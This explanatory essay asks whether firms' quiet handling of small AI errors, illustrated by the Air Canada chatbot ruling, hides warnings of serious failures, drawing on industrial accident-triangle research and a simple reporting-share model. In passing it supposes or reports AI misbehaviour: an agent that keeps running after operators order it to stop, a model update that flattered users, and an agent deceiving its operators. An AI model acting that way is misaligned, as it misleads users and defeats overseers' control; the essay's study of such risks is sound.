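# Whether small, paid-for AI mistakes hide warning signs of larger ones

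## The argument and its terms

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording what goes wrong with AI systems so that other people can learn from it. The idea comes from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which collect reports of small mishaps as well as disasters, on the theory that the small ones give warning. Firms often handle small AI mistakes privately. A firm whose software overcharges a customer can refund the money, settle the claim or correct the program without announcing it, and any of these may be the right way to treat that customer. But handling mistakes privately may also remove evidence that would have helped someone foresee a serious failure. If so, there is a case for making firms disclose some of that evidence.

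### The Air Canada chatbot

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded completed trips.

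Moffatt paid CAD 1,630.36 for two one-way tickets, applied for the discount, and emailed the airline through the winter. On 8 February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a CAD 200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, took too little care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused the customer a loss through his reasonable reliance on it. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people, which Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that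 the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He put the loss at CAD 650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. The total award was CAD 812.02, including CAD 36.14 in interest and CAD 125 in tribunal fees.

If Air Canada had paid Moffatt in February 2023, there would have been no ruling and very probably no news story. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, would probably have no entry on the case either, though Moffatt could still have posted the screenshot online. The existing entry, *Incident 639*, is dated November 2022, when the error occurred, but it cites only six press reports: five from 2024 about the ruling and one from 2025 about insurance. It cites nothing from the fifteen months between the error and the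 ruling. Paying had an obvious appeal for the airline. In National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, the technology lawyer Barry Sookman asked whether Air Canada would have been "better off merely settling with this guy", and added that nobody knew whether it had tried.

Publicity about the Air Canada chatbot case did not establish what caused the error. News coverage around the world presented it as an example of AI making things up. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still described a "fabricated" policy this July, and the OECD's automatically generated summary, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice*, calls the chatbot "AI-powered". But according to National Magazine, an airline spokesperson said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI became available, and the tribunal heard no evidence about how it worked.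 McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, raises the possibility that the chatbot was rule-based and had an inaccurate or outdated script. If so, the error was equivalent to one on an outdated web page, and we can learn nothing from it about how language models behave.

So if the airline had paid quietly, the public would not have learned that the error happened. Even with the case public, the reason for the error never came out, and a forecaster needs that reason. Such explanations are usually missing. The AI Incident Database invites the firms involved to add their own accounts, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found responses for only 5.8% of new incidents since that invitation began. *Incident 639* is labelled "Responded", though the items behind the label are press articles. In one of them, reproduced in the database, the airline told The Register that it would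 comply and considered the matter closed.

### Minor losses, near misses, serious failures and precursors

A minor loss is an error that did real but small harm, such as a wrong charge or a dented gate. Moffatt's loss of CAD 650.88 clearly qualifies. A harder example is a wrong answer that stays on a website for a year and costs two thousand travellers that same sum each, about CAD 1.3 million in all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure, or one model's harm to many people, counts as one incident or many. Here it is more useful to count two thousand minor losses with one cause, since anyone looking for a pattern needs to know both numbers. If the total grows large enough, the episode is also a serious failure, and the early overcharges were part of the damage as well as a warning of it.

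A near miss is an unplanned event that caused no "injury, illness or damage" but could have. The US workplace-safety regulator and the National Safety Council use this definition, which University of Utah's *Safe & Sound* repeats. A traveller who got the chatbot's wrong answer but followed the link and read the real policy before booking had a near miss. A compensated error is a minor loss, even when the compensation is complete. A traveller who overpaid and got every cent back the next morning still suffered a loss, which someone then made good. The tribunal's award of interest rests on the same reasoning, since Moffatt had gone without the money in the meantime.

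A near miss causes no loss, so it is recorded only if someone notices it and chooses to report it. A compensated error involves a customer who had a motive to complain and a payment that somebody had to approve. Findings about near-miss reporting therefore apply only partly to compensated errors.

A serious failure involves death, grave injury, large-scale damage or loss of control over a system. Loss of control counts even when it causes no harm, because it is one of the things people most want to foresee. If a software agent keeps running for an hour after its operators order it to stop, until someone cuts off its access and finds nothing damaged, that is a near miss judged by harm alone but a serious failure here. Some legal definitions of an AI incident count only harm that has happened, while others also include harm that might have happened.

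Most of the argument depends on the last term, precursor, which means a minor loss or near miss produced by a cause that could also produce a serious failure. Calling an event a precursor is a judgement about its cause, whatever its size. Engineers define the term in different ways. In *A Note on Definitions* (2004), written for a workshop on precursors, the National Academy of Engineering defined precursors as events in the chain leading to an accident and a near miss as an almost complete chain, and asked participants not to use the two terms interchangeably. A chapter in the same volume, the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors*, prefers to define a precursor as a situation with some, but not all, of the ingredients of a worse one. Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues (2010), in *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems*, count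 an anomaly as a precursor because it signals severe consequences that may follow from "causes that are discernible from their occurrence today".

NASA's definition of a precursor is the closest to the one used here. It includes sharing causes with disasters, so that link is true by definition and accident data cannot disprove it. Data can still show how many minor losses are precursors and whether anyone can identify them in advance.

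The Air Canada error shows that whether a mistake counts as a precursor can depend on how its cause is described. If McMillan's guess is right, the script was out of date. The cause could then be described as an old sentence about bereavement fares, which could never hurt anyone badly. It could also be described as nobody checking the chatbot's answers against the airline's current rules, which could hurt someone badly if the same chatbot also answered questions about flying with medical oxygen. Both descriptions may be true. With a broader description, more mistakes count as precursors, but each reveals less about where the next failure will occur.

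Nuclear regulators avoid part of this difficulty by listing the events that must be reported. As *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) points out, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reports of many precursors to large-scale harm, even when the event itself came nowhere near causing it. This works because engineers know which systems, such as emergency core cooling, keep a fault from becoming a catastrophe. It is hard to say what belongs on a similar list for a customer-service chatbot.

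### How firms absorb an error, and who does not hear of it

Absorption means dealing with an error so that the matter ends between the parties. A firm can pay for the loss through compensation or a settlement, often in return for the customer dropping the claim. It can give a refund or credit, which customer-service staff may grant without anyone deciding who was at fault. Or it can make a quiet fix, correcting the error without telling the public, a regulator or other firms what went wrong. Many cases involve more than one of these.

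Air Canada attempted two forms of absorption, the coupon and the promised update. The update is known only because Moffatt put the email into evidence and the tribunal described it in a public ruling a year later. The CAD 812.02 was also compensation, but it was not absorption because the tribunal ordered it publicly. Even after the ruling, the repair stayed out of public view. When Ars Technica checked the airline's website, the chatbot seemed to be gone, and the airline did not answer a question about it.

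Settlement leaves the least public record. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* shows that the tribunal closed 4,457 small claims in the year to March 2024, when Rivers decided Moffatt's claim. In 2,023 of them, the parties resolved the claim by consent or withdrew it. Only 966, roughly one in five, ended as Moffatt's did, in a final decision of the kind the tribunal publishes, which excludes consent orders and default decisions. Parties can bargain on a confidential online platform, and they usually get their fees back if they agree. Not every withdrawn claim is a settlement, and most of these disputes have nothing to do with software. The figures also leave out everyone who settled before filing.

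"Hidden" can mean hidden from the firm's own engineers, from other firms, from regulators or from the public. A refund can leave the last three groups unaware of a fault that the engineers understand completely. The engineers can also be unaware, as when an agent issues a voucher and closes the complaint, and no engineer ever hears of it. That is arguably worse, because the engineers are the people who could repair the fault, and a public reporting law would not obviously inform them. Other firms matter mainly when they run similar software, perhaps from the same supplier, and could check their own copy.

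Regulators can also see information that the public can't, as Canadian air travel shows. In 2023 Parliament set up a process in which officers of the Canadian Transportation Agency decide most passenger claims against airlines, and made nearly everything about it confidential. The agency saw each complaint but published only limited summaries of the orders. According to *Cleared for Disclosure*, an account by the law firm AHBL, an Ontario court held in July 2026 that this confidentiality went too far. The court opened the officers' decisions to the public but kept mediation private, so claims that end in mediation will stay out of public view. It found no persuasive evidence that secrecy had made the process more efficient, and it suspended its order for 90 days. AHBL expects open decisions to help passengers, airlines and the media spot patterns in how officers apply the rules.

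### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument for disclosure runs as follows.

1. Small and serious failures of AI systems share causes, often enough for the small ones to give warning.
2. Absorption removes small failures from the view of people who could use them.
3. If those people could see the small failures, some of them would act.
4. The benefit of their acting exceeds the cost of disclosure.

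Therefore the law should require firms to disclose some of the small errors they now absorb.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a related argument, that safety depends on errors staying visible and correctable and that organisations using AI should routinely learn from near misses. They worry mostly about plausible errors that people stop noticing, whereas an absorbed error is one that somebody noticed and dealt with. They describe their paper as a synthesis rather than new evidence, so their agreement with the premises adds little support for them.

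Premise 1 is the shared-cause assumption. It would fail if investigators traced many serious AI failures to their causes and seldom found an earlier small error with the same cause. It would also fail in practice if such precursors existed but were too rare among harmless mistakes for anyone to find. A steady ratio of minor to serious accidents, like the one proposed by the "accident triangle" in industrial safety, would not establish the premise, because unrelated causes can also produce a steady ratio.

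Premise 2 holds only if absorption lowers the reporting share, the fraction of errors of a given kind that reach the person trying to spot the pattern. Comparing a refunded error with a famous one like Moffatt's is a poor test of this, because Moffatt's became famous because the airline refused to pay and the customer persisted for over a year. Many customers whom a firm turns away presumably give up, and they may leave less of a record than a refund, which appears in the accounts. The premise is false if small errors stay visible despite payment, through customers' posts or insurers' claims data, or if they would have gone unseen without payment.

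Organisations that keep good records of small failures but do nothing with them would be evidence against premise 3. The Air Canada case gives a small reason for caution. An employee wrote in February 2023 that the airline had noted the problem, but the ruling a year later does not show whether anyone then changed the chatbot.

Premise 4 fails if the drawbacks of disclosure outweigh the harm it averts. Disclosure takes staff time, reduces customers' privacy, and produces so many trivial reports that useful ones are overlooked. A firm that must disclose every refund may also grant fewer of them. But an opponent has to show that the drawbacks are greater under every workable scheme, because the conclusion asks only for *some* disclosure, and one undemanding scheme that did more good than harm would be enough to support it.

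Requiring firms to record small errors needs its own justification. If a firm's own engineers gain most from the record, the firm already has a reason to keep one, and a legal duty adds little. The case for a legal duty rests on the benefits to other firms, regulators and the public, which the firm pays for without getting anything in return.

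## Whether minor accidents share causes with serious ones

The accident triangle used in industrial safety is the best-known expression of the belief that small mishaps warn of large ones. It shows one serious injury at the top and a much larger number of lesser events underneath. Safety managers have long used it to decide what to report and what to fix, and researchers have checked it against records from mines, building sites and airlines. Those records are the closest thing to a test of whether minor and serious accidents share causes.

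### Heinrich's triangle and Bird's

Herbert William Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Hollnagel (2015) traces the diagram of these ratios to 1929, when Heinrich called it the "foundation of a major injury" and implied that all three outcomes come about in the same way. That implication mattered more than the numbers, because if all 330 accidents happen in the same way and differ only by luck in how badly they hurt someone, an employer can learn how to prevent the major injury by studying the other 329.

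Heinrich took his data from the insurer's files and from records kept at industrial sites, but accounts of how much data he had differ widely. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put it at about 50,000 incidents, and others say 75,000. An engineering paper on metal casting, *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises*, gives 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused death or major injury, 48,334 caused minor injury and the rest caused none. One-thirtieth of 50,000 injuries is 1,666 and a fraction, so someone may well have calculated these counts from the ratio rather than the ratio from the counts.

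Nobody can now check Heinrich's data. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that attempts to find the original research failed, and that Dan Petersen, who co-wrote the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, had only the earlier editions to work from. This matters most for the accidents without injury, which make up 300 of the 330 accidents in the triangle. Insurers learn about injuries through claims, but accidents that hurt nobody produced no claims, and probably few employers in the 1920s recorded them.

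Frank Bird produced a new version of the triangle in the 1960s from a much larger set of 1,753,498 accident reports covering 21 industrial groups. His ratio was one major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. In a passage that Hollnagel quotes, Bird says it is foolish to spend all one's effort on the few serious events when 630 others offer much more to work with. Of the triangle's tiers, property damage is the closest to the errors that firms now settle with a refund.

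### A fixed ratio, shared causes and prevention

People who cite the triangle usually claim that minor and serious accidents occur in a fixed ratio, that they share causes, and that reducing minor accidents reduces serious ones. Any of these three claims could be true while the others are false.

A steady ratio of minor to serious accidents does not show that they share causes. A city might record 5,000 bicycle thefts for every murder, year after year, without thieves and murderers having the same motives. Even when causes are shared, reducing minor accidents may not prevent serious ones. Loose rock in a mine roof can both bruise miners and kill them, but issuing thicker gloves and better helmets would reduce bruises and leave the roof as loose as before. Minor and serious accidents can also decrease together without sharing any cause worth knowing about, as when a firm closes half its sites.

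The case for disclosing small errors requires only that some of them share causes with serious ones. It does not depend on a fixed ratio of minor to serious accidents, which is the weakest of these claims. Heinrich's ratio was 29 minor injuries for each major one, and Bird's was 10. For work in confined spaces, one count from 1991 found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. A ratio averaged over many kinds of work is a poor guide to any one of them.

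People still apply the ratio of one serious accident to 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none, which an American insurance man published in 1931 for industrial accidents in general. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* found a single sand-casting explosion in Chinese government records since 2001 and used the ratio to infer 329 lesser accidents that no one had observed. There is no particular reason to think that explosions of molten metal follow this ratio.

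### What US mines show

Yorio and Moore, who worked at a US government institute for occupational safety, had far better data than Heinrich. American mines must report deaths and injuries to the federal mine-safety agency. They must also report certain events even if no one is hurt, such as an unplanned roof fall, a flood, or a fire that burns for more than 30 minutes. Yorio and Moore linked these reports to individual mines and studied the 27,446 mines that operated for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. They included the years in which a mine had nothing to report, which accident records alone would leave out.

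There were 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, 1,613 permanently disabling injuries, 99,643 injuries that cost working days, 47,643 lesser injuries and 22,140 events with no injury. Drawn to scale, these numbers form a shape that bulges in the middle and narrows at the bottom, unlike a triangle. There are about 33 harmless events for each fatal year, compared with Heinrich's 300 for each major injury. The bottom is narrow because mines have to report only some kinds of harmless event, and the shape of any such figure depends heavily on what people are required to record.

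Yorio and Moore then tested whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. They reported the result as an odds ratio, the factor by which each additional incident multiplies the odds of a fatal year. A value of 1 means no relationship. They calculated it for each type of incident alone, and then for all four types together, adjusting for hours worked.

| Incident in the previous year | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio allowing for hours and other incidents |
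|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury costing working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Most of the apparent link between minor injuries and deaths disappears in the right-hand column. A big mine has more sprained wrists and more deaths than a small one because its workers spend more total hours underground or at the quarry face. The number of sprained wrists predicts deaths only in the sense that it reflects the mine's size, which the manager already knows.

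Disabling injuries still predicted deaths, and so did events in which nobody was hurt. About three quarters of those harmless events (16,445) were falls of rock from the roof or the working face, which can clearly be fatal. Yorio and Moore suggest, while calling it speculation, that these events share causes with fatal accidents more often than ordinary injuries do. That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence for it is weak because the two estimates, 1.02 and 1.01, are very close and their margins of error overlap.

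Their other measure of severity, days lost to injury, gave a similar result. Mines that lost more than 100 working days in a year had 17 times the odds of a death in the next year compared with mines that lost none, or 2.7 times after adjusting for hours worked, which reflect the size of the mine. After the same adjustment, mines that lost between 1 and 16 days were no more likely to have a death than mines that lost none.

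None of this supports a fixed ratio, and Yorio and Moore reject one. They estimate that about 83 near misses affect the odds of a death as much as one disabling injury does. But odds ratios multiply rather than add, so their first set of figures implies about 25 near misses, and the set adjusted for hours implies about 16. Any such ratio changes with the statistical model and with how researchers sort injuries by severity.

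The researchers are more hopeful about prevention than their study design permits. They write that if mines reduce lesser incidents, a fall in deaths "of an unknown proportion should be expected". But the study compares mines that had more incidents with mines that had fewer, and doesn't test what happens when a mine reduces them. A mine with bad rock would have more roof falls and more deaths whether or not its managers paid attention to minor injuries. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up on American mines, again found that less severe incidents can predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats, but this doesn't show that reducing those incidents would prevent deaths.

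The mining study also did not examine causes. Yorio and Moore describe earlier research on causes as mixed. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that accidents of different severity had distinct causes, while Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) found that causes were consistent across severities on British railways. Both results could be right for the kinds of work they covered.

### Why airlines with more incidents can look safer

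In May 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration compared major airlines using all their accidents and incidents, fatal or not. The usual reasoning is that whether an event kills anyone depends partly on chance, so including nonfatal events gives a larger and steadier sample. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested that reasoning in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000).

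They measured danger as a passenger's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. To calculate this, they scored each flight by the fraction of its passengers who were killed, so a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2, and then averaged the scores across all flights. They compared each major US airline's death risk with its rate of nonfatal events between January 1990 and March 1996.

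Barnett and Wang found that airlines with more incidents and nonfatal accidents tended to be safer, the reverse of what we would expect if minor events warned of deaths. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for nonfatal accidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents, where −1 would mean that airlines with more events were always safer and 0 would mean no relationship. Similarly, between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major domestic airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds.

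One explanation is that careful organisations report more. If one airline has 100 minor events and reports 80, while another has 200 and reports 40, the first appears to have twice as many events as the second when it actually has half as many. Airlines that want to learn from their mistakes tend to report a larger share of their events. Reporting may have improved as flying became safer, which could explain much of the long-run trend.

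Reporting habits do a poor job of explaining the differences between airlines. Serious accidents are hard to leave unreported, so if reporting habits were producing the negative correlation, it should weaken as events become more serious, but it gets stronger. Chance is a more likely explanation, and Barnett and Wang give evidence for it in the same article. The seven largest long-established airlines and their defunct rivals had only 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996. USAir had the worst record, with about five times the death risk of the others, but in the previous decade its risk had been about one-fifth of theirs. Barnett and Wang calculated that an airline would do as badly as USAir about one time in nine even if all the airlines were equally safe.

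So the differences in death risk may be mostly noise, which minor events cannot predict. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would need to reach about 0.63 in either direction to pass the usual statistical test, and the largest here is about half that. The result is good evidence against ranking airlines by their incident counts, but weak evidence about whether particular incidents share causes with particular crashes. Barnett and Wang say that safety professionals must learn what they can from every event.

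Minor and serious accidents can also be negatively correlated when every accident is reported. Some minor accidents have no serious version, so their numbers can change independently of the risk of serious ones. Suppose a builder buys a crane so that labourers no longer have to carry bricks. Fewer of them strain their backs, but heavy loads now pass over people's heads, so minor injuries fall while the risk of a death rises. Protective equipment can also produce a negative correlation, by making accidents less severe. If a harness reduces a fatal fall to a bruised shoulder, the site has one more minor injury and one fewer death.

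### Sorting accidents by hazard

All of these difficulties come from adding unlike events together. The triangle ranks accidents by the injury they caused, so a clerk's paper cut sits above a steel beam that slips from a crane and lands on empty ground. Yet the beam would have been fatal if somebody had been standing underneath, while no ordinary change in circumstances would have made the paper cut fatal. Anyone looking for warnings of a death should therefore study the beam and ignore the paper cut, even though the triangle ranks the cut as more serious.

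*Investigated Serious Occupational Accidents in The Netherlands, 1998–2009* (Bellamy, Manuel and Oh, 2014) sorts accidents in a way that avoids this. It divides 23,030 accidents that caused death, permanent injury or a hospital admission among 36 hazards, such as falling from a ladder or touching the moving parts of a machine. Each hazard has a "bow-tie", a diagram with the moment when control of the hazard is lost at its centre. The barriers that should have prevented that moment, such as a guard on a saw, are on the left, and those that limit the harm afterwards, such as first aid, are on the right. Analysts then recorded which barrier failed and whether the problem was in providing, using, maintaining or monitoring it.

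In the Dutch data, the hazards that most often caused serious accidents differed from those that most often caused accidents overall. Of roughly 1,979 victims of serious accidents a year, contact with moving machinery accounted for 425, falling objects other than crane loads for 203, falls on level ground for 69, and extreme muscular exertion for seven or eight. Level falls and muscular exertion are among the dominant types of less serious accidents, which make up about 99 per cent of the total. A safety manager who worked through the most frequent injuries would therefore spend a lot of time on tripping and lifting and might never address moving machinery.

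*Accident types and barrier failures in the construction industry* (Winge and Albrechtsen, 2018) reports a compatible result from 176 Norwegian construction accidents. The types of accident varied with severity, which Winge and Albrechtsen attribute to the hazard and to the kind and amount of energy involved. A beam falling ten metres, for example, can kill because it carries far more energy than a falling sheet of paper.

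Progress in the Netherlands was also specific to certain hazards. The number of serious victims fell by about 49 a year, and nine of the 36 hazards accounted for 47 of that. Falls from scaffolds declined significantly, falls from ladders did not, and cases of people trapped between objects increased. If a single cause, such as a careless workforce, were behind every kind of accident, we would expect more even improvement. Fixing a hazard seems mostly to reduce accidents from that hazard alone. For instance, Bellamy and colleagues found that the number of victims of machines without adequate guards fell from 204 in 1998 to 69 in 2009.

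The Dutch data do not settle the question that matters most here, which is whether minor and serious accidents share causes within the same type of hazard. Bellamy and colleagues postulate that they do, but say that detailed data on the causes of less serious accidents will not be available for comparison. In a 2015 paper, Linda Bellamy went further and concluded that smaller accidents can help to prevent major ones if the accidents compared are of the same hazard type. Her claim is much narrower than Heinrich's, and more believable. A ladder that slips and bruises a painter could plainly have killed him, but we learn nothing from it about the safety of a gas main.

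Hale takes much the same position in *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*. He says the belief that a company can prevent major accidents by studying minor ones is only partly true, and warns that it can mislead. Dunlop's trade article *Beyond the safety triangle* summarises Hale's practical advice as working out which scenarios could lead to disaster and concentrating on incidents that fit those scenarios.

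Even the triangle's critics describe warnings of this kind. Manuele calls it a myth that reducing the frequency of accidents will "equivalently" reduce severe injuries. To show how complicated causes can be, he describes a worker killed by a toxic gas with no colour or smell. The detection and alarm system had been deteriorating for years, and gas often leaked. An auditor recommended replacing the system, but management refused and cut the maintenance staff by a third. The remaining staff could not keep up with repair calls, and supervisors let people enter the area without testing the air.

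Every leak that hurt no one, and every unanswered repair call, came from the same failing system that later killed someone. Nobody could have foreseen that death from the plant's cut fingers and twisted ankles. Manuele is right that the total number of accidents is a poor guide to serious ones, but his example also shows that the right minor events, sorted by hazard, can be a very good guide.

### A test for calling a minor event a precursor

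To decide whether a real event is a precursor, an investigator can take four steps.

1. Name the hazard that escaped control, and establish that it can kill, injure gravely or do large-scale damage.
2. State the cause precisely enough that somebody else could go and look for it in another place.
3. Keep that cause fixed and change only circumstances that vary in ordinary work, such as where people were standing or what time it was. See whether a serious outcome follows.
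4. Find out what kept the harm small. It may have been luck, or a barrier that somebody had put there for the purpose.

An event that passes the first three steps is a precursor, and the fourth step determines how urgent it is. The paper cut fails at the first step. If the beam fell because a worn lifting strap broke, the hazard is a heavy object overhead, the cause is a strap that nobody replaced, and a worker two metres to the left would have died. Only luck prevented that death, so someone should inspect the other straps that day. If the beam had landed in a safety net, the event would still be a precursor, because nets fail too, but it would be less urgent because one working barrier remained.

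The judgement lies mostly in how specifically to describe the cause and how far to change the circumstances. "Poor safety culture" is too broad for an inspector to check, and "this strap, on this day" is too narrow to match any other strap. "Straps in use past their replacement date" is about right. The limit on changing circumstances is needed because any accident could be fatal with enough bad luck. A slip on a wet office floor could break someone's neck, but only in an unusual fall. The same slip beside an unguarded saw could cause a serious injury if the person just put a hand out in the wrong direction.

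The test will sometimes be wrong. To find out how often, a firm should record the test's result when each minor event occurs, before anyone knows what comes later. After a serious accident, it can check whether the test had flagged earlier events with the same cause. Counting how many precursors led to a disaster is a poor way to judge the test, because a precursor can be worth attention even if it rarely leads to one. Over thirteen years, American mines reported 16,445 harmless rock falls, compared with 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year, from any cause. Nearly all of those falls led to nothing worse, but a mine would still be foolish to ignore them.

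## What small AI errors can and cannot forecast

Software faults are more uniform across sites than faults in physical equipment. An inspector who finds a worn lifting strap on one building site learns little about the straps on another, which may be newer or come from a different maker. But if an AI system at one airline refunds the wrong passenger whenever two passengers share a surname, copies of it at other airlines will probably do the same. The several Waymo driverless cars that ran into gates were all using that company's software. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request may produce an error only one time in fifty, but copies of a model with the same settings have the same odds of making that error.

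This is a reason to expect the shared-cause assumption to hold better for AI than for mines or airlines. But a repeated fault is a useful warning only if some repetitions could be much worse than others, and it can help predict only failures that come from faults the system already has.

### The same error with different permissions

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as sending emails or running commands on a computer, as well as produce text. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) trace agent incidents partly to "system factors", meaning how developers trained and set up the agent. A single system factor can cause a whole class of incidents. Their example is an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users. OpenAI suspected that the flattery came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.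 The updated model might praise a user's bad poem, and it might also praise a user's plan to stop taking prescribed medicine.

The harm an agent's error does depends largely on the tools it can use. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to its user's machine that made unintended changes and left the computer unusable. The user would have lost only a few minutes if the machine had held nothing but test files, but patients could have missed operations if it had been a hospital's booking server.

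The test for a precursor allows an investigator to change only circumstances that vary in ordinary work, which include permissions. On a building site, a beam's weight and the height of its fall limit the harm it can do, but the harm an agent can do is limited by its access, which a manager can expand in a minute without changing the model. A month of mistakes that were harmless because an agent could only draft emails is therefore good evidence about what will happen once it can send them.

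Outsiders will seldom be able to use that evidence. Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators need the agent's activity logs, documents on how developers built it, and information about its tools to find the cause of an incident. Public incident databases usually lack these.

### Failures that have no small version

Small errors may give no warning of a serious failure because earlier systems lacked the ability or the opportunity to cause it. In such cases, the absence of warning signs is not evidence of safety. A model that cannot discover unknown flaws in software cannot use one to break into a company, and nobody can tell from its billing errors what a later model could do. Similarly, nobody can learn how an agent behaves on its third day of uninterrupted work if it has never been allowed to run for more than an hour.

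Even when a system has the ability, its everyday errors may have a different cause from its serious misbehaviour. A wrong total on an invoice might be a random slip, while an agent that deceives its operators might be pursuing a goal it acquired by accident in training. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran each task at least 30 times to measure how much of models' error is bias, which recurs on every attempt, and how much is variance, which changes randomly between attempts.

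Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Bigger Qwen3 models were more consistent than small ones on easy questions and tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

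If the study is right, small and large errors come from the same random process, so small errors could be a fair guide to how often large ones will happen. But a single report of a random error is hard to act on, because an engineer who repeats the request will probably see the model get it right. A consistent error is much easier to reproduce from one report. The study did not compare minor errors with serious ones. It mostly measured mistakes on tasks with known right answers, and all the models it tested date from 2025.

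### What a missing report costs

Suppose a fault recurs, usually doing little harm but occasionally doing great harm. Each occurrence has a probability *q* of being serious. Only a fraction *r* of occurrences, the reporting share, are reported to someone who will spot the pattern after *k* reports.

If one occurrence in ten produces a report, the seventh report arrives on average with the seventieth occurrence. In general, if a fraction *r* of occurrences produce reports and an observer needs *k* reports to notice the pattern, the observer has to wait for *k/r* occurrences on average. If a fraction *q* of occurrences are serious, the expected number of serious failures by then is *kq/r*.

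The table shows this calculation for the illustrative values *k* = 7 and *q* = 1/300. This value of *q* is close to Heinrich's ratio of major injuries to other accidents, but nobody has measured *q* for AI.

| Reporting share (*r*) | Expected occurrences by the seventh report | Expected serious failures by then | Chance of at least one serious failure by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.02 | 2% |
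| 0.5 | 14 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 70 | 0.23 | 21% |
| 0.01 | 700 | 2.3 | 87% |

Missing records lead to *kq/r* − *kq* extra serious failures for each fault of this kind, where *kq* is the number with complete reporting. At a reporting share of 0.1, the difference is 0.21. If a serious failure does $10 million of damage, complete reporting would be worth up to $2.1 million per fault, before subtracting the cost of collecting and reading the reports. If the fault could never cause a serious failure, *q* is zero and missing records lead to no extra failures.

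The speed of deployment does not appear in the formula because faster deployment brings reports and serious failures forward by the same factor. With 10 occurrences a day and a reporting share of 0.1, the seventh report arrives after a week on average. With 1,000 a day, it arrives in under two hours. The expected number of serious failures before the seventh report is 0.23 in both cases.

This holds only if somebody stops the fault as soon as the seventh report arrives. If the repair takes another week, a fault that occurs 10 times a day recurs 70 more times and adds 0.23 serious failures. At 1,000 times a day, it recurs 7,000 more times and adds about 23. Fast deployment therefore adds a great deal of damage during the repair, although it adds none while reports accumulate.

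The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, that *r* and *q* stay constant, and that serious occurrences are no more likely than minor ones to produce a report. Occurrences stop being independent once a hostile user discovers the fault and triggers it on purpose. And *q* will not stay constant if firms keep giving their agents more access. An agent that gains permission to make payments may make the same errors at the same rate, but with a *q* ten times higher.

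The least realistic assumption is that the observer recognises seven reports as examples of one fault. If ten firms run the same model and each sees only its own customers' complaints, each firm misses the reports that went to the other nine.

A drop in the share of errors that are reported can look like an improvement in safety. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors in its first year and half of them are reported. In its second year it makes 2,000 errors, but only a tenth are reported now that the firm refunds customers automatically. Reports fall from 500 to 200 while errors double, and the expected number of serious failures before anyone notices a new fault rises from 0.05 to 0.23.

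The firm can guard against this by having staff check a random sample of the system's work. If they find 50 errors and only five had been reported, the reporting share is about 0.1.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Developers can sometimes forecast errors before they happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a small test to forecast the worst that a model will do across far more requests. A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time still has some small probability of complying. A tester can measure that probability, and so how close the model came to complying, even if it never complies during the test.

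1. Choose a behaviour, and collect between 100 and 1,000 test requests of the kind that users will send.
2. For each request, find the probability *p* that the model's answer will show the behaviour. For a fixed answer, the tester can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Otherwise the tester samples many answers and counts.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*). Riskier requests have higher scores.
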